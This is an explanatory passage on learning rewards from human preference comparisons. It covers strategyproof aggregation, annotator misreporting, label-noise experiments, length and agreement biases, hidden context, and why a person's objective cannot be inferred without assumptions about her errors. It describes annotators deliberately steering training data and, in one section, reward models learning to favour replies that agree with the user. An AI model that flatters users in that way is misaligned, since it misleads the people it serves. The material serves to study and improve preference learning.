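Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend this reasoning to learned rewards. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can ever expect to gain by answering according to a reward function other than her own. Let J be the true reward that one annotator gets from the trained policy. Then, whatever data the other annotators supply,

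average J after truthful answers ≥ average J after answers based on any other reward.

An annotator misreports here when she answers as if her rewards were different from what they are. Truthful answers still contain the random errors of the Bradley-Terry model, which don't count as misreporting.

Methods that add up people's rewards fail this test. In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a policy can choose option A, which scores 0.5 on each of two features, or option B, which scores 0.75 on the first feature and 0 on the second. One annotator cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. If both answer honestly, A gives each a reward of 0.5, for a total of 1, while B gives a total of 0.75, so the policy chooses A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, her reported reward for A falls to 0. The reported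 totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the policy chooses B and her actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one strategic annotator can reduce the total reward from an existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, almost to zero by claiming a strong preference for a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose nine annotators each value A at 1 point and B at 0, while a tenth values A at 0 and B at 0.1. The tenth claims to value an irrelevant feature of B so highly that B seems worth 9.1 points to her. B then wins by 9.1 to 9, and the true total falls from 9 to 0.1.

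She can claim such a strong preference just by answering extremely consistently. With β = 1, a gap of 9.1 means picking A about once in 9,000 answers, so in practice she always picks B. The attack works because the method fits a separate reward to each person and then adds the rewards without putting them on the same scale. She would have much less influence on a learner that pooled all ten people's answers to this comparison. Its learned gap in favour of A would fall from 0.87 to 0.65, and A would still win. Pooling isn't strategyproof either, because it implicitly combines preferences using the Borda count, a voting rule that can reward misreporting.

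### Why strategyproof methods can do badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than about 1/k of the best possible total reward. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. According to this theorem, a voting rule that never rewards dishonesty and can produce at least three different winners must always choose the favourite of one fixed voter, called a dictator.

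The proof turns any election into a reward-learning problem:

1. Each candidate becomes an option that the policy can choose, and each voter becomes an annotator. An annotator's first choice is worth 1 point, her second choice almost 1 and everything else almost 0.
2. If the reward-learning method is strategyproof, then so is the voting rule that elects whatever option the method chooses. By the theorem, this rule either has a dictator or only ever elects one of two fixed candidates.
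3. Suppose there is a dictator. Let her rank A first and B second, and let everyone else rank B first and A last. The method chooses A, which is worth about 1 point in total, when B is worth almost k.
4. Suppose instead that only two candidates can win. If everybody ranks both of them near the bottom, the method gets almost nothing.

With ten annotators, the dictator's choice in step 3 achieves a tenth of the best total. The limit also applies to methods that choose at random, though the proof uses a related theorem. If no reward is negative, choosing one of the k annotators at random and following her preferences achieves 1/k of the best total on average. Each annotator has a 1/k chance of getting her own best outcome, so the limit can't be lowered.

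This is a worst case, which arises because the theorem allows people to rank the options in any order. The three people choosing a level of detail avoided it because each had one ideal level and preferred levels closer to it. A method that can assume such structure in people's preferences may be able to reward honesty without ignoring most of the annotators.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method relies on such an assumption. It treats each person's reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as a reply's warmth and detail. It estimates each annotator's weights from her answers, along with a range of plausible weights, then takes the median weight for each feature across annotators. Because the weights are uncertain, it scores each policy by its worst case across all plausible combinations of weights and picks the policy with the highest score.

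The method also assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy is then as warm as possible if the median weight on warmth is positive, and as cold as possible if it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so an annotator who already reports the sign she believes in can't improve the result by exaggerating. In practice, features often vary together. A chatbot can't add much detail without making its replies longer, so annotators may be able to trade influence over one feature for influence over another.

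Even under these assumptions, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median close to zero. The upper bound on what an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per person, so four times as many answers halve it. The answers must also be informative about every policy a false report could produce, not just the best one.

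If everyone answers truthfully, the gap between the method's total reward and the best possible total has two parts. The first shrinks as more annotators take part. The second is proportional to the number of annotators divided by the square root of the number of answers each gives, so doubling the number of annotators requires about four times as many answers from each to keep it from growing.

The first part vanishes only if the median and the average of people's weights also converge as the number of people grows. They do if the weights are spread symmetrically. But if two thirds of people give warmth a weight of 1 and one third give it a weight of −5, the median is 1 and the average is −1 however many people take part. The method then makes the chatbot as warm as possible, even though the total reward would be higher if it were cold. The median isn't affected by how strongly a minority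 feels, which protects it from exaggeration but also means it doesn't reflect strong feelings that are real.

### Paying for truthful answers

With payments, a system can take strength of feeling into account and still discourage exaggeration. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that several proposals for RLHF build on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from economics, which charges people for the loss their reports cause others.

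Suppose one annotator values style A over style B by $3, while two others each value B over A by $1. If all three report honestly, A wins by 3 to 2, and the first annotator pays $2, the total the others lose. If the third annotator instead claims to value B over A by $5, B wins by 6 to 3. Without her report, A would have won and the other two would have been better off by $2 in total, so she pays $2. The result is worth only $1 to her, so she would have done better to report honestly.

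Unlike the median, this method picks the option with the highest total value. But it requires values in money, which ordinary preference queries don't provide. If a designer treated learned reward gaps as dollars, a careful annotator would have more influence and be charged more than a careless one with the same preferences, because β and the scale of reward can't be separated. Researchers would have to ask people to compare replies with amounts of money, which introduces other errors.

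Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and their method doesn't need them. They also describe work by Hao and Duan in which a system repeatedly collects feedback and gives more weight to annotators who prove accurate. Annotators who want to keep their influence therefore have a reason to be honest, but the system needs a way to measure their accuracy. A bonus for correct answers, like the one Wen and colleagues paid, has the same limitation. It can encourage effort on questions with a checkable answer, but not honesty about which reply someone would like to receive.

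### Motive, knowledge and influence

To steer a system effectively, a labeller must care what it learns, know roughly how it learns and supply enough of its training data to affect the result. Paid labellers may lack all three. Many will never use the system they help to train, and their pay usually depends on finishing the work. Kleine Buening and colleagues only raise the possibility that labellers misreport to promote their own views. But in the ultimatum games, people gave up a few cents to influence an AI that only others would meet, so labellers with no personal stake may still have a motive to steer.

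Lack of knowledge seems to be a stronger limit on steering. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Opting In?* (2026), some participants could decide whether to let their choices train an AI and whether to read how it would use them. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. The people who read it may have already cared more about fairness, so reading may not have caused the whole difference. In a second experiment, longer explanations had about the same effect as brief ones.

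The strategies in Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples require the annotator to know much more: what the other annotators want, how the method combines their answers and which features nobody cares about. In the 2023 experiments, participants didn't even know whether the AI would learn to make fair offers or to maximise its own earnings. People in that position can push the system in a direction they approve of, but they can't work out which false answers would serve them best.

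A person's influence depends on their share of the answers on a topic. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons between short and long replies, and honest answers split evenly. If an annotator who gave 100 of those answers switches to always picking the short reply, the short replies' share rises to 50.5% and the learned reward gap to 0.02. But if a specialised topic has only 20 comparisons and she answers 10 of them, the same behaviour raises the share to 75% and the gap to 1.1. Members of a small team of experts can therefore steer the system far more than members of a large crowd, and so can a group of people who agree to answer alike.

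Evidence from outside the laboratory concerns training data other than answers to preference questions. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studies how contributors to the photography website Unsplash changed their behaviour when their works became training data for commercial AI. These contributors decide which works to supply, if any, rather than comparing options for a learner. Some people also set out to sabotage a system, as Twitter users did in 2016 when they taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist and sexist messages.

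A person who trains her own assistant has the most reason to steer it, because she will use it, sees how it responds to her feedback and may be its only annotator. She also has no one to outvote, so when she misstates a preference, she is likely trying to teach the assistant something. For example, she might pick the shorter of two replies, even though she likes it less, to get shorter replies in future. A learner that treats those answers as her true preferences will usually get their direction right, but it may greatly overestimate how much she cares about brevity.

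## When do errors average out, and when do they change the learned reward?

With unlimited answers, there is no sampling error. The data show exactly how often the annotator picks each option in each pair, and the learner fits the rewards whose Bradley-Terry predictions come closest to those frequencies.

Suppose that every pair appears equally often and that the learner can give each option any reward. If it raises the learned reward of option A slightly, the loss changes in proportion to A's predicted chances of winning minus its observed ones, added up over all its rivals. At the lowest loss, no such change helps, so the two totals are equal:

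sum over rivals of the predicted chance that A wins = sum over rivals of the observed chance that A wins.

The learner always gets each option's overall win rate right, but it gets the win rate for every pair right only if one set of rewards can fit them all.

### Errors that fit the model

The annotator in the earlier example values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 4. If her errors follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, she picks the worst outcome over the middle one 27% of the time. The learner still recovers rewards of 0, 1 and 4, because they predict the frequency of every choice exactly and no other rewards can fit her choices better.

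If she is noisier than the learner assumes, only the scale of the learned reward changes, because the learner can't separate β from that scale. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that halving β lowers a 90% chance of a correct answer to 75%. The learned rewards then become 0, 0.5 and 2. All the gaps shrink by the same factor, so decisions about risk stay the same. For example, a 27% chance of the best outcome, with the worst one otherwise, is worth more than the certain middle outcome on both scales: 1.08 against 1 on the true scale, and 0.54 against 0.5 on the learned one.

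The learner does need more data because of the noise. To estimate a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, it needs about 500 answers to that pair, and for a gap of 4 it needs about 5,700. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels. The results still followed the paper's predicted scaling trend, though slightly less closely than without the noise, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

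*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make this kind of error, like Stoc in *B-Pref*. It uses these errors rather than random flips because people are more likely to confuse replies of similar quality.

### Answers flipped at random

Now suppose that the annotator also hits the wrong key with probability ε, whatever the two options are. If she would otherwise have picked A with probability p, the recorded answer is A with probability

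(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below one half, each pair keeps its winner, but the gaps no longer shrink by the same factor. The table shows what happens to the three outcomes when ε = 0.2.

| Comparison | True gap | Wins before flips | Wins after flips | Gap implied by this pair alone | Gap fitted to all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle over worst | 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
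| Best over middle | 3 | 95.3% | 77.2% | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Best over worst | 4 | 98.2% | 78.9% | 1.32 | 1.50 |

The reward gaps are now inconsistent, since the two smaller ones, 0.57 and 1.22, add up to 1.79, but the gap between the worst and best outcomes is 1.32. The fitted rewards are a compromise of about 0, 0.45 and 1.50. On this scale, a 27% chance of the best outcome is worth 0.41, less than the 0.45 for the middle one, so the system turns down a gamble it should take. The gamble is worthwhile when the chance of the best outcome is above 25%, but the system takes it only above about 30%.

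The flips shrink large reward gaps the most because they limit how often the better option can win. With ε = 0.2, it wins at most 80% of the time, so a single pair can never imply a gap above log 4, or about 1.39. A bad outcome and a disastrous one then look almost equally bad.

The flips can even change the order of two options that are never compared directly. Suppose outcomes A, B, C and D are worth 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and the dataset compares only A with D, C with D, and B with C. After the flips, the learner puts A 1.32 above D. It also puts C 0.80 above D and B 0.80 above C, which places B 1.61 above D and therefore above A. Every compared pair keeps its correct order, but the flips shrink the one large gap by more than the two moderate gaps combined.

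If ε is known, the learner can recover p by solving the formula, which is the idea behind corrected losses. The flip rate can also differ between the two positions on the screen. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), unequal rates have the same effect on training as their average when each position is equally likely to hold the better reply. For example, if an annotator rejects the better reply 10% of the time when it is on the left and 30% of the time when it is on the right, the learner can use ε = 0.2.

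### Flipped labels in real datasets

Experiments with real labels mostly agree with this arithmetic. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected replies at random in four public datasets. With 30% of labels swapped, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. The predicted chances moved towards 50%, as the formula predicts, but most pairs kept the same predicted winner.

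Shen and colleagues understate the effect of wrong labels when they conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. If a model was right 70% of the time before labels were swapped and kept 79% of that accuracy, it would now be right about 55% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

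*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how these errors affect the trained model. Each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the model's win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

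Wu trained two language models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, as reward models on Anthropic-HH. He swapped between 10% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels and measured the margin, which is how much higher, on average, the learned reward scores the human-chosen reply than the other one. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and swapping 32.6% halved the larger model's. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%, so someone who checked only accuracy could easily miss the smaller margin.

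The larger model's margins shrank less than the formula allows. On a single pair, flipping 25% of the labels cuts an ideal learner's gap by at least half, because it halves the observed advantage over 50%. Perhaps something other than the labels was already limiting that model's margins, such as having seen the data only once.

Random flips favour no feature, but a real network may rely more on one, such as length, as the signal weakens. The correlation between length and learned reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped, then fell to 0.15 with 50% swapped. Wu also reports 0.39 at 50%, but that figure correlates ranks instead of scores.

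To see how the corruption affects a system's choices, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. He generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and scored the selected replies with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. The score rose by 0.335 when that same model selected the replies, and hardly rose at all when a model trained on 50% swapped labels selected them. Every reward model gave its own selections higher scores as N grew, which was inevitable because the highest of 64 scores can't be below the highest of the first 32.

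The judge in this test was trained on human labels. If the original annotators favoured length, so did the judge, and it would have counted a long, empty reply as a success. The test therefore measures how far swapped labels move a system from what it would learn from the original labels, not from what the annotators wanted. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels are wrong, given that researchers agreed with only about 63% of them. If the researchers and annotators had made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each group was wrong about a quarter of the time.

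### A bonus for length

Suppose instead that the annotator scores each reply by its true reward plus a bonus b for length, and then answers according to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[r(A) + b(A) − r(B) − b(B)])).

This is the standard formula with r + b in place of r, so a learner with unlimited data learns exactly r + b. That reward fits the annotator's answers perfectly, including new ones, so testing how well it predicts them can't reveal the bonus b.

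Some systematic errors are harmless. A bonus that both replies receive, such as the generous rater's extra points, cancels out when the replies are compared. An annotator who says "much better" when she means "slightly better" still picks the right reply. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and found that systematic calibration errors barely changed benchmark scores. When labels were randomized instead, the score on one benchmark fell from 0.804 with 25% of labels corrupted to 0.532 with all of them corrupted.

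A bonus for length doesn't average out, because it favours the longer reply in almost every pair. Suppose a reply of w hundred words is worth 4w − w² points to the annotator. This value peaks at 4 points for 200 words, after which more text wastes her time. If she also adds a bonus of 2 points per hundred words, the learned reward is 6w − w², which peaks at 300 words, where the reply is worth only 3 points to her. With half the bonus, the system writes 250 words and loses 0.25 points. With twice the bonus, it writes 400 words, which are worth 0 points to her. In this example, the loss grows with the square of the bias. The length effects researchers have measured in votes would enter the learned reward in the same way, except that part of those effects reflects useful detail.

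A dataset can look balanced and still contain such a bonus. Suppose half of all users believe a claim and half reject it, and annotators add half a point to any reply that agrees with the user. Replies that support the claim then win as often as replies that dispute it, so counting wins by topic reveals no bias. But the reward model also takes the user's message as input, so it can learn to reward whichever reply agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues note that their measure of bias can be positive for both groups of prompts.

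They suggest that annotators may favour agreement because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that if shared mistaken beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. This fits the strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own messages, but that site also differs from the other datasets in other ways.

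### When answers depend on something the learner can't see

A bonus can also apply on some occasions and not others. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may want a quick one on working days and something better at weekends, but the dataset records only the recipes and her choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but isn't among the learner's inputs, such as a person's mood, the criterion she has in mind or the annotator's identity.

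Suppose the user gives 60% of her answers on workdays, when she ranks a quick recipe first, an ordinary one second and an elaborate one last. She gives the other 40% on weekends, when she ranks the ordinary recipe first, the elaborate one second and the quick one last. Her answers always match her ranking at the time. The table shows how often each recipe wins.

| Recipe | Against quick | Against ordinary | Against elaborate | Average |
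|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ordinary | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Elaborate | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learned rewards are about 1.24 for the quick recipe, 1.55 for the ordinary one and 0 for the elaborate one. The ordinary recipe ranks first although the quick one beats it 60 to 40.

The learned rewards always rank options by their average win rates, because each option's predicted total of wins equals its observed total. If the learner gives A a higher reward than B, it must predict that A does better than B against every other option and wins more than half the time when the two are compared. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its observed total. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, the voting rule that Kleine Buening and colleagues connected with pooled answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for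 any hidden context, provided that every pair is equally likely to appear and the only restriction on the rewards is a small penalty on large values.

Voting theorists call the quick recipe a Condorcet winner because it beats each of the other options head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists failing to choose such an option among the known flaws of the Borda count. The result also depends on which options researchers include. Without the elaborate recipe, which the user never ranks first, the learner would have only the 60 to 40 split to learn from and would rank the quick recipe above the ordinary one.

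Whether the Borda count gets the order wrong here depends on how strongly the user prefers one recipe to the other on each kind of day. If the quick recipe is worth 10 points on working days and 0 at weekends, while the ordinary one is worth 1 and 2, the averages are 6 and 1.4, and the learned order is wrong. If the quick recipe is instead worth 1 on working days and 0 at weekends, while the ordinary one is worth 0.9 and 10, the averages are 0.6 and 4.5, and the learned order is right. She gives the same answers in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

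They also show that hidden context does little harm when it shifts each option's value independently and with the same distribution. The learned order then generally matches the order of average rewards. Normal noise in an annotator's impressions meets these conditions.

Errors that average zero can still change the learned reward. Suppose a warm reply is worth 1 point to an annotator, a plain one 0.8 and a poor one 0. She overrates the warm reply by 2 points on half of her days and underrates it by 2 on the other half. Apart from these errors, she answers with β = 1. The warm reply then beats the plain one 52% of the time and the poor one 61% of the time, while the plain reply beats the poor one 69% of the time. The better reply wins most of the time in every pair, but the plain reply has a higher average win rate than the warm one, 58% against 57%, so it gets the higher learned reward.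 This happens because her changing mood makes the warm reply lose more often to the poor one, but doesn't affect how often the plain reply beats the poor one.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distressing work could cause such shifts in what annotators reward. They argue that the effects act like extra noise if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but do not average out if the same strained state persists across much of the data. The example of the warm reply shows that even centred shifts can matter when they affect only some replies. The paper offers a hypothesis and a way to test it, but no measurements of annotators.

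A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. The options are numbers from 0 to 1. A number below 0.8 is always worth its own value, while a higher one is worth twice its value half the time and nothing otherwise, so every number is worth its own value on average. But 0.9 has the same Borda count as 0.4, because it loses to every number below 0.8 half the time and a win by a wide margin counts the same as a narrow one. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count.

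They also found hidden context in real data. Half of their Anthropic-HH comparisons came from annotators who judged helpfulness, and half from annotators who judged harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Labels used for training | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
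| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Each label may have been correct by the criterion used to assign it, but the combined model ranked the harmful reply higher in a quarter of the pairs. This result shows that hidden context matters, but it is weaker evidence for the Borda count, because many ways of combining two criteria would give a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%.

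A poor fit might indicate hidden context, but it is a weak guide to harm. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, the amount above the lowest loss any predictor could reach, into two parts. The first comes from replies that the model can't tell apart, and the second from preferences that no single set of rewards can explain. In the recipe example, the second part is about 0.11 per answer. It is zero with a bonus for length and about 0.002 with random flips at ε = 0.2, although those flips changed a decision about risk. Dong and colleagues find that a richer description of the replies reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it exposes more conflicts.

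### Errors that depend on the pair

Real slips probably fall between random flips and a consistent bonus, because some pairs are harder to judge than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats this as typical of preference data, with complex or ambiguous prompts producing more disagreement. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, model it by making the chance of a flip depend on features of the two clips. The formula ε + (1 − 2ε)p still applies, but each pair has its own ε. A pair's winner changes only if its ε is above one half. At lower values, the gaps shrink by amounts that vary across the data.

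Wu tested two extreme cases, swapping 30% of the labels in each. When he swapped the labels on the pairs with the smallest margins, the learned signal almost disappeared, but when he swapped those on the pairs with the largest margins, most of it survived. In the smaller model, the small-margin swaps changed the predicted winner in 40% of test pairs, and the large-margin swaps changed it in 23%.

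This is surprising, because a confident mistake adds far more to the Bradley-Terry loss than a mistake on a close pair. Wu suggests that close pairs provide a disproportionate share of what the model learns. But swapping every close pair is also harsher than random guessing, since an annotator who can't tell two replies apart is still right about half the time. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* found no significant difference between three kinds of noise at the same rate.

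Li and colleagues' results are mixed too. They used simulated robots and RIME, the learning method meant to withstand noisy preferences. The table shows the average final score over five runs when 30% of labels were wrong.

| Which labels were wrong | Two-legged walker | Running robot | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
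| Pairs that differ in the force on the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs with nearly equal learned reward | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips with nearly equal learned reward | 369 | 295 | 156 |

For two of the robots, every kind of feature-dependent noise in the table did more damage than random flips, while for the third robot every kind did less. Scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 70 to 228, so many of the differences are uncertain. The pattern was clearer with 10% of labels wrong, where feature-dependent noise gave a lower score than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons.

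How RIME looks for mistakes helps explain this. It flags labels that strongly contradict the current learned reward. A wrong label on a pair with nearly equal learned rewards never contradicts them strongly, so it isn't flagged. However, Li and colleagues call noise "harder to detect" whenever the robot scores lower, and a lower score could mean either that RIME missed more errors or that the errors did more damage for some other reason.

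They also replaced the scripted annotator with AI models that judge images. On a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the smallest model answered wrongly 46% of the time, mostly when the images looked alike. The system trained on its answers scored −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained on answers flipped at random at the same rate, which supports the idea that mistakes on similar pairs can be fairly harmless. The two larger models were wrong 7% and 0.8% of the time, but their mistakes did more damage than the same number of random flips. Those comparisons rest on single runs.

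Li and colleagues stress that RIME often failed to beat three methods that have no defence against noise. At least one of them beat it in 94% of cases with the running robot, 63% with the two-legged walker and 56% with the four-legged one. But this would happen in 75% of cases if all four methods were equally good, so RIME did worse than expected by that standard with the running robot and better with the other two.

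## Can a learner recover the objective without knowing how the person errs?

A learner that knows how often an annotator presses the wrong key, or how much she overrates long replies, can correct for these errors. Usually nobody knows these things. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without further assumptions, a learner can't infer both her errors and her objective from her answers, however many she gives.

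### One set of answers, many objectives

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all her biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Answering a preference query is also behaviour, so the argument applies to comparisons too. There, the planner is the annotator's real way of answering, and the response model is the learner's guess at it. The argument then has four steps:

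1. Unlimited answers reveal how often the annotator picks each option in every pair, and nothing more.
2. Those frequencies depend on both her reward function and her way of answering.
3. For any reward function, some way of answering produces exactly these frequencies.
4. So the answers alone don't rule out any reward function.

The third step is easy to prove, because a person could answer without regard to the reward. But the step also holds in realistic cases. An annotator who values the short necklace reply at 5 and the long one at 4, but overrates the long one by 2 points, picks the long one 73% of the time. An annotator who values the short one at 5 and the long one at 6, and overrates neither, picks the long one just as often.

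In the most extreme case, two annotators with opposite preferences choose the same reply equally often. Suppose one values the short reply at 5 and the long one at 4, and usually picks the better reply. The other values them at −5 and −4, and usually picks the worse one. Both pick the short reply 73% of the time, but a system that gives the second annotator short replies gives her the kind she likes less.

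Armstrong and Mindermann offer a less artificial example from poker. Alice holds a full house, which only one hand can beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite objectives lead to the same choice.

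A system that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee a low loss by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose two replies differ by 1 point and the system can't tell which is better. If it always gives the same one, it may lose the whole point each time. If it tosses a coin, it loses half a point on average, and no other policy guarantees a smaller average loss.

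### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, but simplicity gives little reason to choose between an annotator who wants R and usually picks well and one who wants −R and usually picks badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program that describes the first annotator needs only a few extra instructions to describe the second.

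Some useless explanations are also very short. In one, the annotator has no preferences and happens to answer this way. In another, she wants exactly what she picks, so she never makes a mistake. In a third, she wants the opposite of whatever she picks and is wrong every time. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which any explanation has to reproduce.

A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases and their strength. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer than the useless ones, and part of their evidence is that nobody has found a short realistic one so far. Their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because one can invent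 a language in which a favoured explanation is very short. But the problem of telling R from −R doesn't depend on the conjecture.

More data doesn't help either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the paper, points out that evidence can't change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. A learner that starts out giving R 99 times the probability of −R will still do so after a million answers. This is harmless if the learner only has to predict the annotator's next choice, but a system that acts on the learned reward needs the right one.

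### Assumptions that restore inference

One reply is that people work out each other's preferences every day, and often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how they err. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. They hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

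A learner can recover the order of the options from unlimited answers to every pair if it assumes only that the annotator picks the better option more than half the time in each pair. This assumption rules out the reversed annotator. To learn how much better one option is than another, the learner also needs a rule that connects error rates to reward gaps, such as the Bradley-Terry model. But even the first assumption is false for the annotator who picks the worse necklace reply 73% of the time because it is longer.

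Researchers can also study her errors on questions where they already know the answer. Suppose two replies are equally good for her, but one is 100 words longer, and she picks the longer one 62% of the time. With β = 1, she overrates 100 extra words by half a point, and the learner can subtract this from other comparisons. This correction assumes that the two replies are equally good for her and that her bias is the same elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann describe early work that combined training of this kind with the assumption that people are close to noisily rational. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

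A third source of evidence is how the person reaches a decision. If Alice calculates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she probably wants the money. If she reads Bob's behaviour and calls when she expects to lose, she doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if an observer interprets the steps of her reasoning correctly.

A learner that knows how someone errs may learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person, a finding Hong and colleagues attribute to Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021). Suppose a user can have a quick answer now or a thorough one tomorrow, and the thorough one is worth 10 points to her. A far-sighted user waits whether the quick answer is worth 1 point or 4. A short-sighted user values tomorrow's answer at a quarter of its worth, or 2.5 points, so she waits if the quick answer is worth 1 and takes it if it is worth 4. The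 learner can therefore tell the two cases apart from her choice. But if it assumes she is far-sighted and she takes the quick answer, it will wrongly conclude that the quick answer is worth more than 10 points.

### How much does a slightly wrong response model cost?

Any response model will be at least slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues ask whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the learned reward. They study demonstrations, and measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of

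log(real chance of the action / assumed chance of the action)

over the actions people take. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

Hong and colleagues' first result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of demonstrations and any limit on the divergence, however small, they can construct a person who stays within the limit but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible.

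The construction makes the person behave oddly only at the exact actions in the data. Suppose users set a chatbot's level of detail on a slider from 0 to 1, and one user picks exactly 1. The learner assumes that people tend to choose settings near their ideal, so it infers that she wants a lot of detail. But suppose people whose ideal is 0 are 1,000 times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a millionth of 1. Under an example reward formula from Hong and colleagues, these people do this only about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.003. Yet a setting of 1 is then over 300 times as likely to come from someone who wants 0 as from someone who wants 1.

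This trick doesn't work for preference queries, because they have only two possible answers. If the divergence for a pair is small, the real and assumed chances of each answer must be close. But when one option is far better than the other, even a tiny difference in those chances can greatly change the reward gap the learner infers. With a true gap of 20 points and β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts about two mistakes in a billion answers. If the annotator also presses the wrong key once in 1,000 answers, the divergence is only about 0.01, but the learner infers a gap of 6.9 instead of 20.

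The second result limits the damage when behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some constant c. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further can't make her switch back. Then

average squared error in the learned reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

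Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person's real behaviour and the response model. For a single preference query with unlimited answers, it is enough for the response model to meet this condition. The Bradley-Terry model meets it if reward gaps are limited. In that case, c is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of picking the better option.

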